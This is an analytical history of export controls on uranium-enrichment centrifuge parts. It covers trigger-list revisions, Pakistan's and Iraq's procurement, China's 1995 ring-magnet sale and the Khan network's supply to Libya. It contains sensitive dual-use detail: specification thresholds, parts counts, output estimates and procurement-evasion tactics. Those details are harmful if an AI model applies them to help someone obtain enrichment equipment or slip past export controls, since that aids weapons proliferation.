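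The catch-all paragraph mentions only nuclear explosive activity, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group defines as work on an explosive device or its components. The Group has a separate term for enrichment and other fuel-cycle work outside safeguards, and its rule for listed goods covers both kinds of activity. A government that relied on the Group's catch-all wording alone would have to connect a suspicious order with a weapon, and evidence of an undeclared enrichment plant might not be enough, though national laws can go further.

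To apply a threshold, officials need to know what the goods can do, which the exporter can usually tell them, but a catch-all requires somebody to suspect the buyer. It therefore works best when a government has already discovered the programme, which is a problem if export controls are to substitute for finding hidden plants. A catch-all can still help once one order has exposed a purchasing company, because officials can then stop that company's next order, even for goods that nobody thought to list.

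### How the entries changed

In 2010 the Group started a full technical review of both lists, and in 2013 it adopted 54 amendments. It also set up a standing group of technical experts to advise on further changes. The effect of several decades of revision is visible in the Zangger Committee's texts of 1990 and 2025:

| Trigger-list detail | 1990 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor diameter | 75 to 400 mm | 75 to 650 mm |
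| Strength of maraging steel in rotating parts | 2.05 GPa or more | 1.95 GPa or more |
| Output of a centrifuge's frequency converter | 600 to 2,000 Hz | 600 Hz or more |
| Frequency control | Better than 0.1 percent | Better than 0.2 percent |
| Other conditions for the converter | Distortion below 2 percent, efficiency above 80 percent | None |

All of these changes widen the list. Suppliers might want that because the 1990 text, read literally, left out maraging steel that was nearly as good. Lowering the threshold from 2.05 to 1.95 GPa corresponds to a rotor only about 2.5 percent slower. The 1990 text also limited rotor materials to three groups, which the 2025 text gives as examples. The committee has also added entries for scoops and centrifuge casings. Scoops are easy to make, so listing them helps governments monitor trade more than it keeps a programme from obtaining them.

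A list entry can show what suppliers feared by the time they listed the item. The fear may be much older, since American officials were already discussing small secret centrifuge plants in the early 1960s. An entry does not show that anyone tried to buy the item or that a supplier refused to sell it. A missing entry is even harder to interpret, because suppliers may have thought the item harmless, decided that they could not supervise trade in it, or failed to agree.

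The most recent revisions have barely concerned centrifuges. The committee's changes of November 2025 concern heavy water, which some reactors use, and do not alter the centrifuge entries, apart from any spelling corrections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told delegates at the NPT review conference that the IAEA had published its latest texts, which combine decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025, on 21 April 2026. The only 2025 change the Group described concerns turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it, in the heavy-water production section of the dual-use list.

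### Licences and refusal notices

Article III.2 of the NPT legally binds the treaty's parties, but the lists do not. The committee stated in 1990 that its understandings had no status in international law, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026) reproduces the statement among its current documents. The Group's guidelines are not legally binding either. Its 48 governments adopt them by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. The Group can also loosen its rules by consensus, as it did in 2008 when it allowed exports to India's safeguarded civil plants, although India has kept other nuclear facilities outside safeguards.

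The lists gain legal force when a government writes them into its own law. In 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to set up effective export controls, but it did not make the Group's lists compulsory. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the commission licenses nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy regulates nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) combines goods from several international lists and marks each entry with a letter for its origin, T for the Group's trigger list and N for its dual-use list.

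Countries adopt changes at different times. The Group publishes amendments every year and sends a consolidated version to the IAEA every three years. Each government chooses which publication to act on, and some take longer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, a notice from an American trade law firm, describes a single US rule that adopted changes from both June 2019 and June 2022, so the US took at least three years to adopt the earlier ones. During such a gap, an item may need a licence in one supplier country but not in another.

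The Group takes no collective decisions on licences, so each application goes to one government. Under the dual-use guidelines, its officials should obtain the buyer's statement of what the goods are for and where they will be used. They should also consider whether the goods suit that purpose and whether the buyer has a record of secret purchasing. Even a false location is useful, because officials or intelligence agencies can check whether a factory at that address could plausibly use the goods. An ordinary commercial order may not provide this lead.

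Refusal notices connect these separate national decisions. Since 1992, a government that refuses a dual-use export has been able to notify the other members, which have agreed not to approve such a transfer without first consulting it. If a German office refuses to license a balancing machine and the buyer then approaches a Swiss firm, the Swiss office can learn why Germany refused and may discover that the buyer has given two different explanations. It can still approve the sale, and the system gives no warning if the second supplier is outside the Group. The arrangement is weaker for unlisted goods, because the guidelines only encourage governments to share information on refusals under a catch-all.

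These notices are a poor measure of what the controls stopped. Members exchange them in confidence, and the Group's public history gives no totals. It states only that few parties to the NPT have been refused goods and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Even a complete count would miss orders that firms declined without applying for a licence, and it would include refusals to buyers who later found the same goods elsewhere. Only evidence from the buyer's side can show whether a refusal left a programme without the part.

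## Purchase records from Pakistan and Iraq

A Dutch inquiry, several trials and declassified American and British papers cover many of Pakistan's purchases for its centrifuge program in the 1970s. Inspectors pieced together Iraq's purchases from the late 1980s after the 1991 Gulf War. Most of the known sellers were established European firms, and many of their sales broke no law.

### What Khan took from the Netherlands

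In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did contract work for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), Urenco's Dutch partner. He never worked for Urenco itself, and an MP used this distinction in a British parliamentary debate to argue that Urenco deserved no blame (Hansard, 1979). The distinction made little practical difference. Khan visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a study by a Dutch arms-trade campaigner that draws on court records and government files, reports that he later translated technical papers on the G-2, a German centrifuge.

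Khan left for Pakistan in 1975, and Dutch ministries later investigated. The Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (1979) stayed secret until December 2005, but parliament received an edited version in 1980, which the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland quotes. Officials wrote that they could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them on. But they found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and so saved considerable time setting up a pilot plant.

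The edited version left out the 4M, then the most advanced Dutch centrifuge. According to the website, the secret text reported that Khan had obtained parts of the 4M technology, but the passage quoted by the Dutch radio programme Argos (2004) says only that he may have seen the drawings. Later evidence of copying is stronger. Boureston reports in Nuclear Engineering International that investigations in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004 supported the Dutch findings, and that Pakistan had copied UCN's CNOR/SNOR machine.

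Khan probably also learned which firms could make the parts. FDO itself and the French company Calorstat, both UCN subcontractors, later took orders that served Pakistan's programme.

### Tubes from Tilburg and valves from Switzerland

Van Doorne Transmissie, a vehicle-transmission firm in Tilburg, made the largest known Dutch sale. Slijper writes that it shipped 6,200 maraging steel tubes to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979, and that customs officers at Schiphol airport held back another 300 that final month. *The Khan Affair*, a 1980 cable to Washington from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague, gives the Dutch government's figure of 6,500, which probably includes the 300 held back.

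It is less clear what the tubes were. The embassy called them centrifuge casings, but other evidence suggests that at least some were meant to become bellows. By April 1977 Henk Slebos, a university friend of Khan's who had become one of his main suppliers, had shown a former employer a sample only 10 cm across and 10 cm high, which is very short for a rotor. In February 1979 two UCN employees visiting Calorstat found Dutch tubes there, and their hosts said Calorstat had an order to put a groove in them. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Pages 2-4 from FCO 96949* (1979) reports that British officials regarded Calorstat as a possible major supplier of bellows to Pakistan.

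How many centrifuges the shipment could equip depends on how the tubes were used. If each centrifuge used one tube, the shipment would equip 6,200 machines. If the tubes were bellows for a four-section rotor, each machine would need three, one for each joint, and the shipment would equip about 2,070. Even the lower number exceeds the roughly 1,600 P1 machines in the small plant described earlier.

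In Switzerland, VAT sold Pakistan valves, and CORA Engineering sold it much more. The U.S. State Department's *Paper on Activities by Swiss Firms* (1980) described a complete installation for feeding uranium hexafluoride into the enrichment plant and called CORA the programme's main contractor. It also alleged that a Swiss firm had helped to provide 500 rotors, possibly for centrifuges, in the spring of 1980. These claims are less certain than the Dutch figures because American diplomats wrote the paper to push the Swiss government into acting, and they could not name the firm in the rotor allegation.

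### Why most of the sales were legal

When Britain tried to stop VAT from selling valves in 1979, a Swiss official named von Arx replied that his government had no legal basis for intervening. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Page 18 from FCO 96949* (1979), he said the trigger list in Swiss regulations covered centrifuge assemblies but not their parts. He added that Switzerland had once proposed listing each component, and that Britain and the United States had been among those who refused. His government was willing only to try to talk VAT out of the sale.

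The wording of the list was probably not the only obstacle. In October 1979 Swiss officials told Washington that they were taking steps to prohibit such sales, but the U.S. State Department believed that CORA, and possibly VAT, kept supplying valves until May 1980. The department also described CORA's equipment as "specially designed and prepared" for Pakistan's plant. The NPT uses nearly the same phrase, so the Americans may have been arguing that the existing rules already covered the equipment. A Swiss memo, Dodis' *Problemkreis Pakistan* (1979), records that the federal energy office regarded American threats of economic pressure as blackmail, although officials also considered some Swiss exporters irresponsible.

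Dutch prosecutors had a similar problem of proof. Slijper reports that VDT's managers were convinced the tubes were for centrifuges, but a court acquitted the firm in 1984 because nobody had proved that it developed them specifically for that purpose. An official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had already admitted to the U.S. Embassy in The Hague that steel tubing did not generally need a licence, though the ministry expected traders to recognise nuclear uses and apply for one.

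The other Dutch cases achieved little more. FDO was also acquitted. A court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but he won on appeal because it was unclear whether he had received the summons. Slebos was convicted of exporting an oscilloscope without a licence, but his one-year sentence was reduced on appeal to a suspended six-month sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders, about €9,000.

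### Warnings and diplomatic pressure

Officials also failed to use information they had. The Ministry of Economic Affairs knew of VDT's deal from the start, according to Slijper, and a spokesman said the firm had ignored spoken and written warnings. In April 1977 Slebos's former employer told a UCN security officer about the sample tube and about centrifuge drawings that Slebos had shown him. A ministry official and a domestic security service agent were present, but the service chose not to pursue Slebos. If VDT spread its shipments evenly, about 5,000 of the 6,200 tubes left the Netherlands after that conversation.

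Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later gave a different reason for inaction. He said the Americans had twice asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan, in 1975 and 1986, because they wanted to follow him and learn more. If he is right, intelligence agencies gave up a chance to deny Pakistan technology so that they could keep tracking what it bought. Richard Barlow, who analysed Pakistan's programme for the CIA from the mid-1980s, remembered frequent American complaints about Slebos and Khan that the Dutch ignored. The two accounts mostly concern different years, but they conflict over 1986.

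American diplomats were pressing other suppliers by then. They sent foreign governments about 300 formal requests over roughly three years from November 1978, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. A West German diplomat answered that his country's controls were more than adequate. Sweden worried about how to control goods that were not on the list. Britain had banned exports of frequency converters after discovering a Pakistani order, but it was wary of going further. In *Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959*, Hurd (1979), then a Foreign Office minister, wrote that export controls should stay at a minimum for the sake of the economy, and that officials should examine whether buyers had other sources before adding new controls.

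The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the tighter controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years. But the agency was judging its own government's campaign, and the CIA had warned in December 1978 that Pakistan might obtain the main missing components anyway.

### Iraq orders a factory

Iraq faced a more detailed export control list. Wood and colleagues (Physics Today, 2008) date the start of its secret centrifuge programme to summer 1987, three years after the Zangger Committee had listed centrifuge parts. Boureston puts the start in the early 1980s. The committee's rule did not bar direct sales to Iraq, but orders for listed parts would have pointed to an undeclared enrichment programme.

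Iraq's centrifuge programme made little progress until German engineers joined it. Several of them had worked for MAN, a German partner of Urenco. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, says that Bruno Stemmler recruited a former MAN colleague, Karl Heinz Schaab, in early 1989 by telling him about a research project at the University of Baghdad. Schaab's own account, also held by the institute, describes a meeting in Austria that spring. Most of the discussion was about flow-forming tubes, and Walter Busse, who had run metal production at MAN's technology company, answered questions from Iraqi scientists. If shaping a thin tube depends mainly on practice, these conversations may have helped Iraq as much as some of the machines did, and a list of controlled goods could not cover them.

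The engineers also supplied drawings. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Iraq received blueprints for the G-1, an older German design, and a nearly complete set for the TC-11, an advanced Urenco centrifuge with a carbon-fibre rotor.

Iraq then ordered equipment and materials for a centrifuge factory at Al Furat. The table lists some of the orders in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Key Contracts or Orders for the Al Furat Gas Centrifuge Manufacturing Facility*.

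| Item | Seller | Date of order or contract |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-controlled machine tool, the first of several | Schaublin | 16 November 1988 |
| Aluminium alloy tubes | VAW | 19 January 1989 |
| Flow-forming machine | H+H | 22 January 1989 |
| Turning machine for trimming cylinders | Neu-Magdeburger | 22 January 1989 |
| Aluminium forgings for covers, rings and discs | Metalchem | 22 January 1989 |
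| Maraging steel | Eurocom | 24 January 1989 |
| Electron-beam welding machine | Leybold | 30 January 1989 |
| Furnaces | Degussa and Leybold | February 1989 |

Six of these orders date from the same twelve days. Together they look like equipment for a production line making rotating metal parts, but each seller saw only its own orders, and an ordinary engineering firm might buy any one of the machines.

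No joint nuclear list covered raw metal or general-purpose machines until 1992. Iraq planned to import the steel and the flow-forming machine separately and make the rotor tubes itself. The steel would become a listed item only when it was made into tubes inside Iraq, where no exporter had to apply for a licence.

H+H had a special reason to cooperate with Iraq, which had secretly acquired half of the company in 1987, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *H+H Metalform*. A control that relies on exporters to report suspicious customers is of little use when the customer owns half the exporter. Officials elsewhere did not always look closely at exports. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* describes two American exports to Nassr, an Iraqi state enterprise, that nobody referred to the State or Defense Departments for review. Nassr bought equipment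 for a site that Western intelligence documents linked to centrifuge manufacture.

### How far Iraq had got

Iraq built a modified version of an old Urenco design and tested it just before the war began in January 1991. It planned to have a cascade of 500 G-1 type machines running in 1996. Western officials have treated 1 to 2 SWU a year per machine as a plausible output for that type, so the cascade would have produced 500 to 1,000 SWU a year. At that rate, it would have needed about five to ten years to make 25 kg of weapon-grade material from natural uranium, though a working factory could have added more machines.

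Iraq clearly lacked complete drawings of the carbon-fibre machine. It also lacked the parts and blueprints Khan offered, because it feared a sting operation and turned him down. The list of contracts is weaker evidence of what Iraq lacked, because it gives the dates of orders, not deliveries, and omits anything a firm declined to sell.

Inspectors' counts are a better guide to what arrived. In 1992 the IAEA completed an inventory of about 603 dual-use machine tools with known nuclear uses, according to Mednews' *Does Iraq Have The Bomb?* (1993), and inspectors found five electron-beam welders. Iraq had therefore obtained a lot of manufacturing equipment, but because the war interrupted the programme, nobody knows whether the remaining shortages would have stopped it.

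### Two gaps in the lists

The list was too general to stop many of Pakistan's purchases, and Iraq's got through because it was too narrow. Each later revision would have helped. Detailed entries like those of 1984 would have given governments firmer grounds to stop exports of specialised parts, although VDT could still have argued that it had not made its tubes for centrifuges. That argument would not have worked under the 1992 dual-use list. Neither change would have made officials act on warnings they already had, so lax licensing was a separate problem in both cases.

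Two later Dutch cases show the limits of listing more goods and refusing more licences. In 1985 Slebos tried to export 10,000 steel balls, 4 mm across, which he described as bicycle parts. UCN's centrifuges used balls of the same size. The ministry proposed adding such balls to its control list but never did so, and Slijper could find no reason why. The ministry also refused Slebos a licence for a Japanese lathe and won the resulting court case in 1986. His lawyer said that within months the Pakistani buyer had obtained two identical machines directly from Japan, which would mean the refusal delayed Pakistan by a few months at most.

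### What purchase records leave out

Purchase records can reveal routes, quantities and sometimes prices. In a 1999 interview cited by the Institute for Science and International Security, Khan said that front companies in countries such as Japan and Singapore charged his programme commissions of 15 to 25 percent. One intermediary's accounts suggest that the markup was sometimes higher. In 1981, a Swiss company that Slebos had set up resold equipment worth 800,000 guilders from the Dutch electronics firm Philips and made a profit of 450,000 guilders. If the company did no other business that year, Pakistan paid at least 56 percent above the Philips price. Even a markup of that size is unlikely to deter a government that wants a nuclear weapon.

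Many of the people who produced these records had interests to protect. VDT's manager told reporters that his tubes were common goods that anyone could order, and the Dutch government left the 4M out of the version it gave parliament. Buyers also hide evidence. A photograph in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* (2003) shows the miscellaneous equipment that inspectors found filling a building at Rashdiya, near Baghdad, in 1995 or 1996. The equipment was meant to disguise the building's purpose.

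A more basic problem is that purchase records come mostly from programmes that somebody exposed. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, write that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years depended heavily on foreign supplies. Their count can include only known programmes, and programmes that made most of their own parts would be harder to discover, so the known cases probably overstate how much programmes need imports. They may also understate what controls achieved, because a state that gave up after its first few refusals would leave little evidence. Even Iraq's many purchases in Europe gave analysts only a partial picture of its programme during the 1980s. The full scope emerged because Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors.

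## China's 1995 sale of ring magnets to Pakistan

In 1995, twenty years after Khan left the Netherlands, his laboratory was still buying centrifuge parts abroad. That year it bought ring magnets, which help to hold a rotor upright, from a company owned by the Chinese state. Supplier governments had published detailed lists of centrifuge parts eleven years earlier, but the magnets still reached Pakistan. American officials then had to explain in public why they did not punish the sale, so both the deal and their reasoning are on record.

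### The order and its discovery

According to the Washington Times (2010), China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation, sold the magnets to Khan's research laboratory at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment site. The subsidiary handled its parent's imports and exports, including nuclear equipment, according to Iran Watch's *China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC)*. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (September 1996) cites press reports of 5,000 magnets, a price of about $70,000 (about $14 each) and three deliveries between December 1994 and mid-1995.

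American intelligence discovered the sale, apparently without help from export licensing. According to a Hoover Institution article that is very critical of the Clinton administration, the State Department learned of it in December 1995, and the National Security Agency had an intercept with the details. In January, American diplomats quietly asked the China National Nuclear Corporation about the magnets and were told that it had "no information". The Washington Times made the sale public on 5 February 1996, more than six months after the last delivery, in a story reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996).

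The 1995 sale may not have been the first. The Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* mentions reports from 1989 that China had supplied special magnets to stabilise Pakistan's centrifuges.

### How many centrifuges the magnets could serve

The number of centrifuges the order could equip depends on the bearing, because the designs covered by the trigger list that the IAEA published in 1990 use either one ring magnet or two. The order would equip 5,000 centrifuges if Pakistan's machines used one magnet each, or 2,500 if they used two. Both figures assume that every magnet was usable and went into a new machine.

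The output of those machines is also uncertain. Boureston estimated that the designs Khan saw in the Netherlands could produce 2 to 5 SWU a year per machine. The magnets could therefore have served a plant with a capacity of 5,000 to 25,000 SWU a year, enough to make between 26 and 130 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium. The top of that range is about five times the output of the small hidden plant described earlier.

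Alternatively, the order may have added no capacity. The Congressional Research Service cites a trade-press report that the magnets were a "future reserve supply" for the existing plant at Kahuta. To tell whether the magnets were for a large expansion or were spare parts, an analyst would need to know not only the size of the order but also how many magnets Pakistan already had and how often its centrifuges broke.

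### Whether a loose magnet was a controlled item

China argued that ring magnets were not on the trigger list, and the United States agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. The list covered complete bearings but did not list the magnets separately. American negotiators appealed instead to the spirit of the NPT, which they said ruled out anything that would help a state without nuclear weapons to develop them.

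Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, made a stronger legal argument in testimony recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation* (1997). He said that the magnets were made specifically for centrifuges, and that China had broken the NPT by exporting them without international inspection. China had joined the treaty in 1992, so Article III.2 bound it whether or not a committee had listed the magnets. The Los Angeles Times also reported that the magnets were made to fit Pakistan's centrifuge, but noted that car windscreen wipers and stereo equipment use the same kind of magnet.

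Milhollin's argument is sound if the magnets were made to order, but no court or international body ruled on it. The trigger list would not have settled the question for China anyway, because China did not belong to the Zangger Committee or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Chinese government could have controlled the magnets without a list entry, as committee members were free to do, but if it wanted to allow the sale, it could point to the missing entry.

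The buyer's identity should have made the decision easier. A nuclear trading company delivered thousands of magnets to a laboratory known for enriching uranium, which leaves little doubt about their use. It does not prove who designed the magnets or why, the point on which the Dutch case against VDT failed.

### What Beijing said it knew

Chinese officials never gave a full account of the sale. The Congressional Research Service reports that Vice Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing did not deny it but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". According to the Los Angeles Times, China refused to confirm or deny the sale in the later negotiations. Chinese officials said that such a deal, if it had happened, would have been routine and unlikely to interest senior leaders.

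Washington accepted China's claim that its central authorities did not know about the sale. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), the president's press secretary said the United States had no information to contradict the claim. He repeated the Chinese suggestion that central authorities might not normally regulate a $70,000 sale. Robert Einhorn, who dealt with non-proliferation at the State Department, told the Senate hearing that China's export system had treated the magnets as general commercial goods. He added that China had told the United States it had removed the official responsible for the company from his post.

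The claim is plausible, but there was evidence against it. China's cabinet, the State Council, directly controlled the parent corporation. According to the Congressional Research Service, CIA director John Deutch told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale. The defence secretary reportedly agreed, while officials from the Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative's office said there was no solid proof. Observers noted that all three offices had an interest in promoting trade with China.

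Some critics treated proof of the sale as proof that Beijing had ordered it. Senator Craig Thomas (1996), in *Transfer of Nuclear Technology to Third Countries*, said he had seen some of the intelligence and found it overwhelming, but he was discussing whether the transfers had happened, which the administration also came to accept. A speaker at a House International Relations Committee hearing went further and said there was evidence that Chinese government officials had "orchestrated" the transfer, but that evidence is not in the public record.

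Even if Beijing's explanation was true, it revealed a serious weakness in China's export controls. A plant of 1,600 simple centrifuges with two magnets each would need 3,200 magnets, which at $14 apiece would cost about $45,000. An official who reviewed only large contracts would miss that order, even though it would supply magnets for every centrifuge in the plant.

### Why Washington imposed no sanctions

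The decision depended mainly on Section 825 of an American law that Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* identifies as the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994. The act had amended the rules of the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that helps foreign customers finance purchases of American goods. To cut off that financing under Section 825, the administration had to find that the Chinese government had wilfully aided or abetted Pakistan's nuclear programme outside safeguards. Evidence that a state-owned company had sold the magnets was not enough.

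On 8 February 1996 the White House (1996) said it had made no determination and could not waive sanctions before making one. At the end of February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Export-Import Bank to suspend financing for deals in China for one month while he sought more information. Einhorn later testified that the United States had acted for three months as if sanctions were in force and had approved no Export-Import Bank loans to China. But the Congressional Research Service reports that the bank approved a loan guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft by mid-April, so the freeze was either shorter or less complete than he suggested.

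The administration had several reasons to avoid a finding against China. Boeing and Westinghouse warned the White House that sanctions would hurt their business there, and Christopher wanted Chinese support for talks on a Korean peace treaty. Relations were already poor because China had fired test missiles into waters near Taiwan in March. The penalty was also far larger than the sale. James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, complained at the Senate hearing that the law put $10 billion or $20 billion of loans at risk over a sale he valued at $50,000.

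On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not sanction China or Pakistan. Officials gave different accounts of the finding. Lynn Davis, an under secretary of state, said the administration had come to believe that senior Chinese leaders did not know of the transfer, according to USINFO's *Transcript* (1996) of her press conference in Beijing. Einhorn first told senators that the sale had not violated Section 825, but when Senator Carl Levin pressed him, he corrected himself and said the administration had been unable to determine whether Beijing acted wilfully. His corrected answer is more careful, and it means that the decision not to impose sanctions did not clear the Chinese government.

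### The pledge of May 1996

China's part of the settlement was a public statement on 11 May, in which a foreign ministry spokesman said that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." The statement did not mention ring magnets, and American officials reportedly said that China had rejected repeated requests for a broader public promise. The Los Angeles Times nevertheless reported that China had agreed specifically not to sell such magnets. John Holum, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later said at a press conference in Beijing that the Americans had confirmation that the pledge included the magnets, according to USINFO's *Transcript*. The most likely explanation is that China gave the assurance about magnets privately.

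Critics doubted that the pledge was new. China had said since 1984 that it asked buyers of its nuclear exports to accept IAEA safeguards. A report by the Congressional Research Service (2002) calls the 1996 statement a "reiteration". Senator Ted Stevens objected at the hearing that China had already claimed to follow this policy when the magnets were sold.

The pledge's wording did close one gap in the NPT, which lets a seller argue about whether a part was designed for nuclear use. The pledge depends mainly on whether the facility receiving help is under safeguards, which is usually much easier to establish. The word "assistance" is also broad enough to include loose magnets, spare parts and technical advice that aren't on any list.

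The pledge required China to give up little. It did not affect China's $500 million contract to build a power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, because Pakistan had asked the IAEA to apply safeguards there. It also did not prevent cooperation with Iran, which had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards but was suspected of running a secret weapons programme.

A possible breach of the pledge soon came to light. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, summarised a Washington Times report on a secret CIA memorandum of 14 September. The newspaper said the State Department had protested to China on 30 August about the alleged delivery of a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment for Pakistan's nuclear facilities. A delivery before 11 May would not have broken the pledge. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Chinese Proliferation Cases* (1997) lists the case under October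 1996, but it seems to date cases by when they became public, since it lists the magnets under February 1996. Einhorn testified in April 1997 that the administration had raised concerns about certain activities but had no basis to conclude that China had acted inconsistently with its promise. Milhollin, asked whether China's nuclear behaviour had improved, said he did not know.

### China joins the supplier groups

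The United States then used the pledge to seek changes in China's export controls. Davis said in November 1996 that the pledge would be the foundation for activating a nuclear cooperation agreement the two countries had negotiated in 1985. The administration first had to assure Congress that China was not helping unsafeguarded nuclear programmes and had practical means of preventing such help. Davis described the American equivalent as legislation, regulations, lists of controlled items and review by several agencies. By April 1997 China had told Washington that it was drafting its first nationwide rules for both nuclear and nuclear-related dual-use exports.

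China joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997. That month, a senior official said in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (1997) that President Clinton would send Congress the certifications needed to put the 1985 agreement into effect. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

Joining the committee brought China into the export control system, but the magnets are still not clearly listed. The committee's current entry describes a bearing assembly, as the 1990 entry did.

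### A leak or a lever

The sale got past export controls because the supplier was outside both groups, the part had no entry of its own, and the price was too low to attract attention in Beijing. Pakistan received the magnets, and China escaped sanctions. But a Chinese refusal probably would not have delayed Pakistan for long. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials tacitly admitted Pakistan could make the magnets itself and would almost certainly do so once Chinese supplies stopped.

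Einhorn's testimony supports a more favourable reading, in which the dispute gave Washington leverage over China. He said that the threat of losing bank financing had contributed to the settlement, and that threats often work better than sanctions because a penalty already imposed can no longer serve as an incentive. A minor sale thus led to a pledge, which became a condition for cooperation that China wanted. If Chinese controls improved as a result, the benefit could far outweigh the harm from 5,000 magnets.

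The order of events fits this account but does not prove it. China had joined the NPT before the sale, and in 1995 it supported making the treaty permanent. Milhollin told senators that China was also pressing for the 1985 agreement to take effect, which gave it a commercial reason to tighten its rules. China might have joined the Zangger Committee for that reason even if nobody had discovered the magnet sale. Its entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group is even harder to credit to the dispute, because it came eight years after the pledge.

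One discovered sale also cannot show how many others escaped notice. American intelligence was already watching Kahuta, and the seller was a state nuclear company that shipped directly to the laboratory there. A small order through an unknown trading firm for an unwatched plant would have been much harder to detect.

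## What component purchases revealed about hidden plants

American intelligence was already watching Pakistan's enrichment site when it discovered the ring-magnet sale. Using purchases to expose an unknown programme or plant is harder. The table classifies five cases by how much purchases revealed. "Found" means that trade in parts exposed a secret programme before the state had a working plant. "Partly read" means that purchases showed a state was equipping a plant, but not where. "Missed" means that the plant came to light without any known help from purchases. "False alarm" means that governments mistook an ordinary purchase for a centrifuge purchase.

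| Case | What purchases showed | What they did not show | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, up to 2003 | Intent, design and planned scale | Whether Libya could make the parts work | Found |
| North Korea, 2002 to 2003 | Intent and approximate scale | Location and output per machine | Partly read |
| Natanz in Iran, 2002 | An interest in centrifuges, years earlier | Location | Missed |
| Fordow in Iran, 2009 | Nothing on the public record | Existence and location | Missed |
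| Iraq, 2001 to 2003 | Plans to make rockets | Iraq had no centrifuge programme to find | False alarm |

Iraq's programme before 1991 would also count as partly understood from its purchases. On the public record, nobody located a working plant from a parts order in any of these cases. Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and the table cannot include programmes that are still secret.

### Libya and the Khan network

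By the mid-1990s Khan was selling centrifuges as well as buying parts for them. His associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, told Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 or 1995. Iran paid about $3 million in cash, according to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Libya approached Khan in 1997 and eventually ordered a complete plant.

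Libya ordered 10,000 P2 centrifuges. At 2 to 5 SWU a year each, they would have had 4 to 10 times the capacity of the small hidden plant described earlier. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the London defence institute RUSI, estimates that Khan had to buy or make about a million parts for them. Many came from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian firm with about 30 staff that also made car parts. Tahir placed an order worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

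The police concluded that SCOPE's managers believed they were making equipment for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant whom Tahir had placed in the factory, collected the drawings after each part was finished and said he was protecting trade secrets. The police may have wanted to clear a Malaysian company, but their account is more credible because SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of ordinary aluminium that was not on any control list. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) describes some of the metal as partly machined tubes and rods, ready for computer-controlled machine tools to cut to their final shape.

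Intelligence agencies discovered the deal by penetrating Khan's network. The WMD Commission, a US presidential panel that reviewed intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reported that by 2000 agencies had information that the network's centrifuge shipments were going to Libya. That was about three years after the first deliveries and well over a decade after Libya had started work on centrifuges. The commission's chapter on Libya, *Case Study*, calls the penetration invaluable.

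In autumn 2003, American and British agencies learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, would carry centrifuge parts from the Persian Gulf towards Libya. Deutsche Welle's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that German authorities contacted the shipping company and an American warship escorted the vessel to port. On 4 October, officials at Taranto in Italy removed five containers. The Inspector General of Police listed the parts in SCOPE's boxes, including 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings. The equal numbers suggest that each centrifuge needed one of each, so the shipment would have contained enough of these parts for about 22 percent of the machines on order. The listed parts total about 25,400, or 2.5 percent of RUSI's figure of a million.

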